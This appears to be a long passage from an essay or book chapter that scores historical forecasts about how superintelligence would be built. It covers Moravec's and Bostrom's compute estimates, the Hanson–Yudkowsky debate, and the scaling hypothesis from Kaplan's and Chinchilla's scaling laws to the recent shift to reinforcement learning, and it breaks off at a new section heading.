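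Bostrom, in the 1998 paper that defined superintelligence, used Moravec's figure as a lower bound and worked out an upper bound from the brain's wiring. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal:

10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷,

which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹². Reaching the lower bound would take about six doublings, and reaching the upper one about sixteen. With a doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom put the first between 2004 and 2008 and the second between 2015 and 2024.

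These forecasts held up well. Bostrom reported in a 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Supercomputers had passed 10¹⁷ by 2018, and in the early 2020s consumer graphics cards costing around $1,000 reached roughly 10¹⁴ at low precision. Moravec was less accurate about memory. He estimated that matching a brain would take 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes, and an ordinary home computer still has only tens of gigabytes of working memory.

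Somebody who thought machines would never be intelligent could have made the same forecasts about chips, so their accuracy mostly confirms that computers kept getting faster. Moravec's more distinctive claim was that AI improves as fast as its researchers' computers do. He used it to explain why AI made little progress between 1960 and 1990, even though computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful. According to Moravec, AI researchers had not benefited because shrinking budgets kept them on machines that ran about a million instructions a second, barely enough to match an insect.

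This explanation had consequences people could check, so it was never ad hoc₁ in Zahar's terms, even though it could look like an excuse. Chess programmers had kept their access to the largest computers, and chess programs had improved throughout. The explanation also implied that the rest of AI would advance again once researchers had more computing power, and it did.

Both writers estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, which is separate from the computation needed to train one. Training GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take about 95 years at 10¹⁴ operations a second and five weeks at 10¹⁷. Moravec partly anticipated that training and running would have different requirements. He imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, that would process large training sets and distil them into "arrays of settings" for engineers to copy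 into every robot. Developers now do much the same when they train a model once and run copies of it for millions of users.

Yet he thought humanlike AI would have to wait for cheap hardware, because he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million supercomputer making one artificial human when real ones were plentiful. He seems to have missed an implication of his own point about copying. If a trained system can be copied at almost no cost, it can be worth spending far more than $20 million to train the first one.

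### Where the software would come from

Moravec noticed that as computers improved, learning replaced hand-coding, and he expected the same shift across robotics. On machines running ten million instructions a second, programs that read printed text used hand-built feature detectors. At ten times that speed, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best later ones learned everything from data.

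Bostrom also preferred machines that learn to programs whose knowledge is entered by hand. His example of the second kind was Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, in which people typed in facts and rules of thumb for a program to reason with. Bostrom doubted that this approach would ever persuade a sceptic that superintelligence was near. He thought a machine should have cameras, microphones and robot limbs, and learn as a child does, with help from contact with adults.

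He based part of his case on brain experiments. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the part of newborn ferrets' brains that normally handles sound, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one area of cortex can learn to do what another normally does, each ability probably did not evolve separately, and a few general learning rules might produce most of them. Later AI research has supported that general idea, since one kind of network can now learn to handle text, images and sound.

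Bostrom's choice of learning rule has not held up. Engineers train almost all modern neural networks, including language models, with backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the error in the network's output to find how each connection should change. Bostrom wrote that backpropagation was fine for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose steeply with size. He also pointed out that it needs an exact error for every output, and he did not see where that would come from outside a few specialised tasks.

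Both objections were reasonable in 1998. Better chips and network designs later resolved much of the first. Text prediction resolved the second, because the next word in a text supplies the correct output, so nobody has to label it. Bostrom favoured Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, supplemented by rewards and perhaps by rules still to be discovered. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by about 2012, but language models were developed without that knowledge.

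In a 1998 paper, Bostrom backed the broad family that language models belong to but dismissed the method used to train them. A reader who used the paper to decide which laboratories to watch would have chosen ones working on computational neuroscience.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a wider range of paths: artificial intelligence, brain emulation, biological enhancement of human minds, direct links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. The variety was part of his argument, since if one path failed, the others could remain open. Success on any of them would also have fitted the book, which critics of the feasibility premise object to.

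One claim in the book bears directly on language models. Bostrom wrote that anybody who built an AI that understood natural language as well as an adult would in all likelihood either have general human-level AI already or be a very short step away from it. How this has turned out depends on what counts as understanding. If the fluent models of 2023 understood language that well, the step was longer than he suggested, because they still failed at a great deal of ordinary office work. Otherwise, the claim has yet to be tested. He gave no test for deciding, so a defender could choose either reading.

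### A mind designed by hand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, had a much more definite route in mind. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first intended to build a superintelligence itself. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed doing so with a "seed AI", which would begin less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it surpassed people, much as in Good's argument.

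The plan's target date of 2010 was a goal, though people sometimes quote it as a failed forecast. Yudkowsky wrote that it was not the most likely date. He chose it as the deadline for finishing before somebody used nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules, to destroy humanity. Missing it is therefore weak evidence about his judgement of how fast AI would advance.

Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would take a tremendous amount of original programming and design. He denied that "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" would be enough, or even a few simple principles and a lot of knowledge. In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message listing the project's first goals, Yudkowsky (2001) said that the parts should first work separately and then produce one "choreographed" thought. He meant that the team would have worked out in advance exactly how the thought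 would happen and built the machinery for it. Developers of language models, by contrast, choose the network, the data and the training method, and then have to study the result to find out how it works.

One part of Yudkowsky's plan, starting with programming, looks better now. He wanted to start an AI industry with a programming tool that would find bugs and make software cheaper to write. He hoped companies and volunteers would then help improve the open-source AI behind it. He called source code the natural domain of AI. Programming did become one of the things language models do best, though they learned it from code people had written.

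Yudkowsky (2006) was scathing about neural networks. In a chapter drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that some early researchers had believed a layered network trained by backpropagation would be intelligent, and he compared their wishful thinking to alchemy. He objected that they could not say why it should work. This left open the possibility that it would work, but a reader of the passage would not have expected it to.

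In the same chapter, Yudkowsky feared that people might reach AI by accumulating algorithms that worked, without understanding how the whole system operated, a warning that fits language models well. He called the assumption that large computers were the key to AI extremely questionable, but he also thought that better hardware reduces how much AI's builders need to understand. His extreme example was natural selection, which produced human intelligence with enormous computation and no understanding. He doubted that a thousand times more hardware would produce anything close to a thousand times more intelligence, but added that doubt alone was not reliable when nobody could do the calculation.

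Yudkowsky allowed for the possibility of a route like the one companies took, but he treated it as a danger and worked on a different one. Someone who believed his 2006 chapter would have been less surprised by language models than someone who believed his 2000 plan, but he did not say in the chapter which methods would work or when.

### The debate with Hanson

The economist Robin Hanson also expected superintelligence, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about nearly everything else. Replying to the draft chapter, Hanson (2006) said in *Two draft papers* that he had trouble accepting one idea: that a single, fairly isolated AI could suddenly go from negligible to overwhelmingly powerful.

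Hanson argued that when knowledge comes in many small pieces that others can use, growth happens in the largest system that can share them. Genes spread within a species, so a family gains less from its own useful mutations than from those of the rest of the species. Ideas spread by language and trade, so most of the ideas anyone uses come from other people. He asked why improvements in one AI would not spread to other AIs and to people in the same way. Sharing ideas is far easier within one head than between heads, yet no individual out-invents the economy. For one AI to pull far ahead of everyone else, its advantage in sharing improvements internally would have to be enormous.

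Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest. They debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* from 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges and later essays. Yudkowsky used the word "foom" for a rapid, local rise in one AI's abilities, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He usually pictured a brain in a box in a basement. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together, with no single project far ahead.

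Hanson thought it slightly more likely that brain emulations would come before hand-coded AI, but Yudkowsky expected AI first. Neither gave a narrow range of dates, and Yudkowsky said he did not know which decade AI would arrive in.

No AI has yet gone from modest to overwhelming ability within weeks, and progress since 2020 has been spread over years and several competing companies. This is closer to what Hanson forecast. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once an AI is good enough at improving itself, and he could say that none has reached that point.

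### Who was right about what

A sensible way to score the early forecasters is to compare how much later events would have surprised their followers. This comparison is an informal likelihood ratio, and it doesn't require deciding whether a loosely worded forecast was strictly true.

Yudkowsky judged Cyc, Lenat's knowledge database, more accurately than Hanson did. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought it contained almost no knowledge of the real world. He suggested replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play exactly as before, but Cyc could do little more than count and perform some simple logic. By 2011, Hanson allowed that Lenat might have collected too little content or the wrong sort. Language models have since overtaken Cyc on almost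 everything, without using its database.

Yudkowsky's forecast about emulation was also closer than Hanson's. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI has advanced enormously. This should count for less, because Hanson had put the odds near even.

Hanson's forecast about whether AI systems would share what they learn has held up better overall than Yudkowsky's, but people still argue about the details. Yudkowsky saw that every AI project in 2008 had a different design and concluded that they could hardly share anything. He thought that even two AIs built alike would form their ideas in what amounted to different languages. Hanson replied that new technologies often start in many forms and then settle on a few. AI developers did largely settle on neural networks, particularly the transformer. Engineers can attach a trained language model to a system that processes images, and they can sometimes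 combine two models by averaging their parameters.

The averaging, however, generally works only for models that began as copies of the same partly trained network. Language models trained separately cannot directly exchange what they have learned, and developers often train new ones from scratch. Some readers therefore think Yudkowsky was right on this point. Others answer that one model can learn a good deal from another's written output. Hanson was plainly right that designs would converge, but whether trained networks share their contents easily depends on how much effort still counts as easy.

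Improvements to algorithms have spread quickly. Yudkowsky expected an AI's improvements to itself to stay local because they would not fit anybody else's code. Many systems now use transformers, so a better transformer can help with speech, pictures and text. But people have made most of these improvements so far, and his argument was about an AI that rewrites itself.

The forecasts about computing power are the most relevant to language models. Yudkowsky insisted that better algorithms would matter much more than bigger computers. He roughly estimated that a mind about as intelligent as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. Hanson, by contrast, wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

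Something very like that happened in 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet far outperformed its rivals. Its methods were mostly decades old, but graphics chips let its developers train a much larger network. For most of the following decade, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. The main processor in a 2008 desktop could perform at most about 10¹¹ operations a second, so training GPT-3 on one would have taken about 95,000 years.

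Yudkowsky's defenders reply that researchers in 2008 would still have had to invent the transformer if they had been given today's chips, but might have got a long way on their own computers if they had been given today's papers. They add that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and that by 2023 people could run small language models on a laptop. Perhaps thinking takes little computing power and only finding the right network takes a lot.

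But the laptop models were much worse than the best ones, and they did not keep learning as a person does. The thought experiment shows that algorithms mattered too, which Hanson could accept. Yudkowsky later attributed the heavy use of computing power to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". He could be right that a much better program is possible and nobody has been clever enough to write it. Even so, anyone who relied on his views in 2008 would have been very surprised by how much AI gained from larger computers.

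It is harder to say who was right about human knowledge. Hanson thought an AI would need the vast stock of know-how that civilisation has built up, and Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could skip much of it. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that it was a narrow tool and that he had always allowed for those. Language models later supported Hanson's view, since they are first trained on a large share of everything people have written. The more recent turn to reinforcement learning slightly supports Yudkowsky's, but it is applied to models already trained on all that text.

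Yudkowsky has also claimed GPT-3 as support for his view. He later said that Hanson's view implied no such system should exist, because Hanson expected each skill to need its own training. By his account, he had pointed out in the debate that people can design cars without a part of the brain for car design, and GPT-3 then generalised even more widely, from a simpler design, than he had argued. Searches of the published debate have not found the car example. He did argue there that human-level AI would be able to work across many fields, but a system can have broad abilities without a simple design. He also said that only a few deep insights, perhaps ten, separated existing programs from human-level AI, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones. The transformer looks like a deep insight, but turning GPT-3 into GPT-4 seems to have taken many small ones.

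Hanson's forecasts were somewhat better than Yudkowsky's, mostly because of what he said about computing power. Someone who gives enough weight to his expectations for Cyc could call it a draw, and some readers still think Yudkowsky had the better arguments, apart from his contempt for large, simple networks. Hanson also wrote the sentence that best anticipates language models, when he said that superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". But he wrongly expected the content to come from projects like Cyc.

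Hanson also wanted to rely on ideas that had already made successful predictions, because people cannot easily tell an explanation that fits the past from one they have bent to fit it. This is close to the worry about accommodation. He used ordinary economics to forecast that designs would converge and improvements would spread, and these forecasts did well. Yudkowsky drew much of his view of computing power from human evolution. Because human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, he inferred that most of the difference in ability lay in the algorithms. That inference explained something everybody already knew, but it misled him about the next decade of AI.

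Both men assumed that people could build a superintelligence, so no result in their contest could have counted against that premise. The results show which of them understood the route better. The table covers the main forecasts of all five writers. "Open" means that events up to late 2026 do not settle the forecast.

| Author | Claim | How specific | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | An ultraintelligent machine will probably exist before 2001 | Date and rough probability | Failed |
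| Good | The first one will probably use a very large neural net, learn by reinforcement and be good at language | Kind of machine, no design | Fits the leading systems; strictly open |
| Moravec | Cheap machines will match the brain's computing power in the 2020s | Speed, memory, price and decade | Roughly held for speed, failed for memory |
| Bostrom | Supercomputers will reach 10¹⁴ operations a second by 2004–2008 and 10¹⁷ by 2015–2024 | Numbers and dates | Held |
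| Bostrom | Learning is more promising than hand-coded knowledge | Two named approaches | Held |
| Bostrom | Backpropagation does not scale well | One named method | Failed |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Several paths lead to superintelligence | Paths named, none required | Open |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Adult-level language understanding is at most a very short step from general AI | No test for understanding | Disputed |
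| Yudkowsky | Simple principles and a lot of hardware will not be enough; AI needs a great deal of original design | Clear contrast between methods | Language models count heavily against it |
| Yudkowsky | People might build AI without understanding how it works | A warning, with no method or date | Fits language models |
| Yudkowsky, in the debate | AI will come before brain emulation, and Cyc will not work | Named alternatives | Held on Cyc, ahead on emulation |
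| Yudkowsky, in the debate | A human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop | Named machine, unknown program | Open; nobody has done it |
| Yudkowsky, in the debate | One AI will surge ahead of everyone within weeks or hours | Timescale, but no date | Has not happened; open |
| Hanson, in the debate | Cyc is promising, and emulation is slightly more likely to come first | Named system; odds near even | Failed on Cyc, behind on emulation |
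| Hanson, in the debate | Designs will converge and improvements will spread | Direction only | Held |
| Hanson, in the debate | Ability will come mainly from content and computing power | Direction only | Held so far |

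## The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent when given enough computing power and data. Of the claims people made about how superintelligence could be built before language models took off, it came closest to what happened, so it is the best place to look for a real prediction. Its first part is that a language model's errors in predicting text shrink smoothly as developers train it at larger scale, and its second is that shrinking errors bring general ability. By 2022 researchers had tested the first part thoroughly, but the second was still mostly conjecture.

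In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. According to the strong form, once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they only need to make it larger, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. According to the weak form, researchers can scale up each component of a mind, but they still have to invent the components one at a time. Gwern thought OpenAI was betting on the strong form and its rival DeepMind held the weak one.

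### How prediction error falls

Researchers measure a language model's errors by its loss. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that came next. If p is one quarter, the loss is 1.39. Researchers average this over a large body of text the model has not seen. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next.

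Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that when they divided their compute as efficiently as they knew how, the loss followed a simple formula:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Multiplying the compute by ten lowers the loss by about 11 percent, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. A loss of 4.00 would fall to 3.56, and another tenfold increase would take it to 3.17. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The network's shape hardly mattered: the loss of a network with 6 wide layers was within 3 percent of that of a network with 48 narrower layers.

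Kaplan and colleagues took the exponent from their own experiments, much as a physicist calculates the wavelength of sodium light from interference fringes. On Worrall's account, those experiments therefore could not support the idea that loss follows a power law at every scale. GPT-3 could support it, because OpenAI trained it with far more compute than the earlier models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, extended the trend by a factor of about a hundred and found at most a slight departure from it. The curve might easily have flattened, and Gwern had thought it was already starting to.

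This was a good prediction, but it came from a rule that nobody could explain, like Bode's law, which worked until astronomers found Neptune. Dario Amodei, who guided the work at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023) that scaling was "almost entirely an empirical fact". His rough guess was that a model learns common patterns first and rarer ones later, so each tenfold increase in scale captures more of them.

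Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curve had to level off somewhere. Their equations for compute and data contradicted each other at about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than three times what was used to train GPT-3, though they said this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They speculated that language models might reach their best possible performance at that point. That guess was wrong, because models trained with much more compute have kept improving.

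The first apparent problem for the scaling hypothesis was Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that its loss on several kinds of text was noticeably off the trend set by smaller models. Either DeepMind had trained it on too little text for its size, or the trend was bending.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave good reason to think that language models were being trained on too little text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. But they had used the same learning-rate schedule for all their training runs, whatever the length. The schedule controls how quickly the adjustments to a network get smaller, and one that is too long for a run gives a worse result than one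 of the right length. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with schedules matched to the length of each run, and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

One of their three methods used the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the cost of having a limited network, and the third is the cost of having limited text. Since compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can reduce one cost only by increasing the other, and the best model balances them.

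"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" predicted that Gopher's budget would have been better spent on a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text. DeepMind then trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

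Hoffmann and colleagues kept the core idea that loss falls smoothly with scale but changed an auxiliary claim about how to allocate compute. Lakatos would have called this progressive, because the change led to a new prediction that came true. Still, anyone who had followed the 2020 paper closely would have built the wrong model. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on one or two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) mentions a later finding that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text. The term "scale" was therefore less precise than the smooth curves suggested.

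### From lower loss to general ability

Kaplan and colleagues said researchers still had to find out whether lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. The fullest argument that it would is in Gwern's essay.

Gwern argued that the last small improvements in a language model's loss require the most intelligence. A network learning to predict text character by character starts with a loss of 8 bits per character. It gets to about 5 by learning that *e* is more common than *z* and that spaces come every few letters. Learning to spell brings the loss down to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the network's sentences start to make sense. Gwern offered these numbers only as illustrations. Later improvements are much smaller. A model that always picks the right pronoun for a character called Janelle, instead of guessing between *he* and *she*, lowers its loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.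 Knowing that ice cream in a freezer will not melt lowers it even less. People can predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, so a model that matched them would have to get a great many of these rare, difficult cases right.

He admitted that this had always felt to him like a magic trick. Perfect prediction may require understanding, but training might need more text than exists, or a network too large for anyone to build. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to.

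The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the enthusiasts' case into four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding compute and data.
2. The loss may keep falling until only the true randomness in text remains.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Models become smarter quickly enough along the way for this to matter.

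nostalgebraist accepted the first three and rejected the fourth. If most of the important abilities came only with the last sliver of loss, the argument could be correct and have no practical consequences.

The evidence for this doubt was reasonable. BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did roughly as well on many of the same tests once researchers had trained it on examples of each task. Perhaps scale had only made existing abilities more reliable. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in hospital. nostalgebraist expected GPT-4 to still make such mistakes, though less often, and expected larger models not to be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. nostalgebraist thought they would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but expected little to come of this.

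That last forecast failed badly. Four years later, language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But nostalgebraist was more candid than most forecasters, and published the post as an unfinished draft, no longer endorsed all of it, and added a note about early results in which some abilities appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

In a comment on the post, a reader called janus explained how a smooth improvement can produce a sudden jump. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90 percent of the time will complete the task with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent. At 99 percent per token, the probability is 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is 90 percent. Amodei described a similar pattern in addition, where the probability a model gave to the correct answer rose from one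 in a million to one in a thousand long before the model started getting sums right.

The second part of the hypothesis was always much vaguer than the first. In 2023 Amodei said that developers could sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures, but could not predict when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. Gwern asked in his essay whether anyone had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's abilities would appear, and answered, "Not that I know of."

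He also wrote, incorrectly, that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure is in bits and the second is in nats, which use natural logarithms. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by only about 25 percent. If anything, this helps his case, because a smaller improvement in prediction had brought the same gain in ability.

### What people forecast, and when

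The best-known early statement of the hypothesis is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat those built on an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton expected the pattern to continue because computation keeps getting cheaper.

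Sutton would have been wrong if the best systems of the 2020s had relied on hand-written grammar and logic. But he named only search and learning as the methods that scale, and did not mention language models or give a date for general AI. He also wrote that researchers should build systems that can discover things as people do, not systems that contain what people have already discovered. A network trained on a large share of human writing does not fit that advice well, so his later criticism of language models was not a change of mind.

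Amodei's forecast was broader than the paper he worked on. In early 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, about "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. In it he argued that clever new techniques matter little compared with about seven things. Four were the amount of compute, the amount of data, the data's quality and breadth, and the length of training. Another was an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal through reinforcement learning. The last two concerned keeping the calculations numerically stable.

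Most of what is known about the document comes from Amodei's own later descriptions. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, concludes that he was not rewriting history, and his role in the 2020 scaling paper makes his account easy to believe. But he said that when he saw the 2019 results, he thought scaling had about a 50 percent chance of going all the way. He also told Patel in 2023 that after GPT-3 he wondered whether developers should turn to reinforcement learning instead of making models much larger, and was surprised by how far plain scaling kept working.

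Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, seems to have held the view even earlier. Amodei recalled that shortly before OpenAI started in 2015, Sutskever told him that "the models, they just want to learn". That is too vague to be a useful forecast, but what OpenAI did afterwards was more specific. By Gwern's account, its leaders changed the organisation's legal structure so that it could raise money for larger training runs, and they spent roughly $5 million on the compute for GPT-3. Google and DeepMind had more hardware but had not tried it. Five months after GPT-3 appeared, nobody else had announced a comparable model even a tenth of its size, which suggests that OpenAI's larger competitors had not thought the result was obvious.

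Gwern wrote his essay only after seeing GPT-3, so he cannot be credited with predicting it. He acknowledged that he had been "highly skeptical" of people who believed in scaling when he first took an interest in AI in 2004. In 2020 he had expected OpenAI's next model to be about half the size it was, and had suspected that larger ones would hardly be worth the cost. He credited a few people he thought had been right all along, including Moravec, Sutskever, Amodei and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

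His forecasts of what would follow GPT-3 were better than his record before it. He expected models with trillions of parameters to be possible and useful. He also asked whether people would soon be discussing a much larger network, trained on text, video and other data, as the basis for an agent that learned thousands of tasks by reinforcement, including programming. In 2025 he answered his question in a note, "Roughly, yes." But in the same essay he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race among AI companies, which it eventually did.

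In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he wrote that "the curves have not bent". He rightly thought that getting models to write out their reasoning would bring further gains, and that automated mathematics might be close to a breakthrough. He also expected the large technology companies to be too frightened of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT came out six months later, and he has since called this his most important wrong prediction. He had expected large vision models to stop being fooled by tiny, deliberate changes to images, but conceded in 2025 that nobody had yet shown this.

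### How the recipe changed after 2024

Until about 2024, most of the progress came from larger networks and more text. Developers then turned to reinforcement learning on checkable problems and to longer reasoning, which gave them other ways to use compute.

Long reasoning helps partly because it lets a network do more computation. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, or about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token for a model the size of GPT-3. An answer of 100 tokens therefore takes about 3.5 × 10¹³. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of working, it uses about a hundred times as much computation on the same question without getting any larger. It can also try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Reinforcement learning makes the longer working useful by rewarding the kinds that lead to correct answers.

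Training on checkable problems also removes a limit of predicting text. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model trained to continue human writing has to reproduce the mistakes the writer would probably make. A model rewarded for a correct proof has no such reason to stop at the level of the people it learned from, which matters if language models are to become superintelligent.

Amodei thinks reinforcement training continues the earlier scaling trend. In the 2026 interview, Patel said there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement like the one for text prediction. Amodei replied that scores on mathematics contests rise by about the same amount each time developers multiply the reinforcement training by a given factor, and that Anthropic had found this for a wide variety of tasks. Patel then raised an objection he associated with Sutton, that if developers have to build special practice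 environments to teach a model to use a spreadsheet or a web browser, perhaps it lacks people's basic ability to learn. Amodei answered that the practice is meant to produce general skill. He compared it with the move from GPT-1, which learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, to GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web and generalised much better.

Sutskever has moved the other way. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow. He thought making models another hundred times larger would make a difference but not transform what they can do. According to The Decoder, he reasoned that training text is finite and that adding resources to reinforcement learning no longer guarantees a leap in ability. Two of the people with the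 best claim to have foreseen the success of scaling therefore disagree about whether it will continue.

Whether the original hypothesis gets credit for the gains since 2024 depends on whose version we use. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues gets none, because it describes the loss in predicting text and reinforcement learning has a different goal. Sutton's essay gets more, because it named search and learning as the methods that benefit from more computation, and a model that tries several approaches to a problem and learns which ones work is doing some of both. Gwern can claim some credit for his question about reinforcement learning. So can nostalgebraist, for suggesting in a reply to janus that reasoning needs a critic that can reject a bad line of thought, though the post had expected little to come of language models' reasoning.

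Amodei has the strongest claim, if his 2017 document was as he describes it, because it listed reinforcement as one of the objectives that could scale. But this breadth makes the hypothesis harder to test. In 2023 Patel asked him what he would conclude if scaling stopped working before human-level intelligence. Amodei said he would suspect the text-prediction objective, which might give too little weight to the rare tokens that matter most in difficult programming, and would try some kind of reinforcement instead. So the hypothesis left the choice of objective open, and he could have turned to reinforcement whether text prediction succeeded or failed.

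Amodei had at least named it in advance, and his view can be tested. If he is right, gains from reinforcement learning should keep growing with compute and spread to tasks that nobody can score automatically. He says that both are happening, but he has a little doubt about the second for tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. I would give the broad version of the hypothesis partial credit for the recent gains, and the text-only version very little.

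### Who held the view, and why

Several people who believed in scaling also argued that AI is dangerous. In 2023 Amodei said that a model learns facts about the world from predicting text, but that this training doesn't determine what it should value, so scale doesn't guarantee good values. Sutskever left OpenAI and founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Gwern added an appendix to his essay arguing that large networks may learn to plan and pursue goals even if developers remove all human writing from their training data, because treating things as agents is a useful shortcut for prediction. Sutton's essay doesn't discuss danger, and one can accept all of it without worrying about AI.

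None of these people seems to have reached the scaling hypothesis by starting from the premise that superintelligence can be built. Amodei had read Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil by about 2005 and thought what they described looked far away. AlexNet's success in 2012 persuaded him that AI was starting to work, and he later worked on speech recognition at Baidu. He tried adding layers, training for longer and using more data, and the results kept improving in the same regular way. At first he assumed this was peculiar to speech, but between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same pattern in other areas, including video games and robotics. Sutton drew his conclusion from the history of AI, and Gwern largely from GPT-3.

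The scaling hypothesis does not follow from the premise that people can build a superintelligence. They might do it by emulating a brain or by some method nobody has thought of, and large, simple networks might still be a dead end. Yudkowsky accepted the premise for two decades while expecting AI to look very different from language models.

Gwern made a much better argument in the other direction. If simple networks become generally intelligent with enough compute, and people can afford enough, then general AI is feasible. He guessed that GPT-3 made about twice as many errors as a person in predicting text. By extending the curve relating errors to compute, he estimated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost around $10 trillion in 2020. If the cost of a given level of performance halved every 16 months, it would fall to about $1 billion by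 2038. He called the extrapolation irresponsible, and a small change in the curve's exponent would change the estimate enormously. No known training run has come close to that amount of compute, yet models already outperform most people at mathematics and programming. They reached that level sooner than his calculation suggested, helped by training that his curve did not cover.

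## What skeptics said would not happen

People who doubt that superintelligence is coming have also made forecasts, and theirs are often easier to check. A barrier claim says that machines, or machines of a certain kind, cannot pass a named point. It is proved false as soon as one of them does, whereas the feasibility premise is not disproved by any number of years in which nobody builds a superintelligence.

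Skeptics differ in what they rule out. Hubert Dreyfus, Roger Penrose, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that computers cannot match human thought, which comes close to denying the feasibility premise. Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and François Chollet criticized language models and similar networks but think some other design could succeed. Rodney Brooks and Paul Allen mostly said progress would take much longer than enthusiasts expected.

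### Claims about every computer

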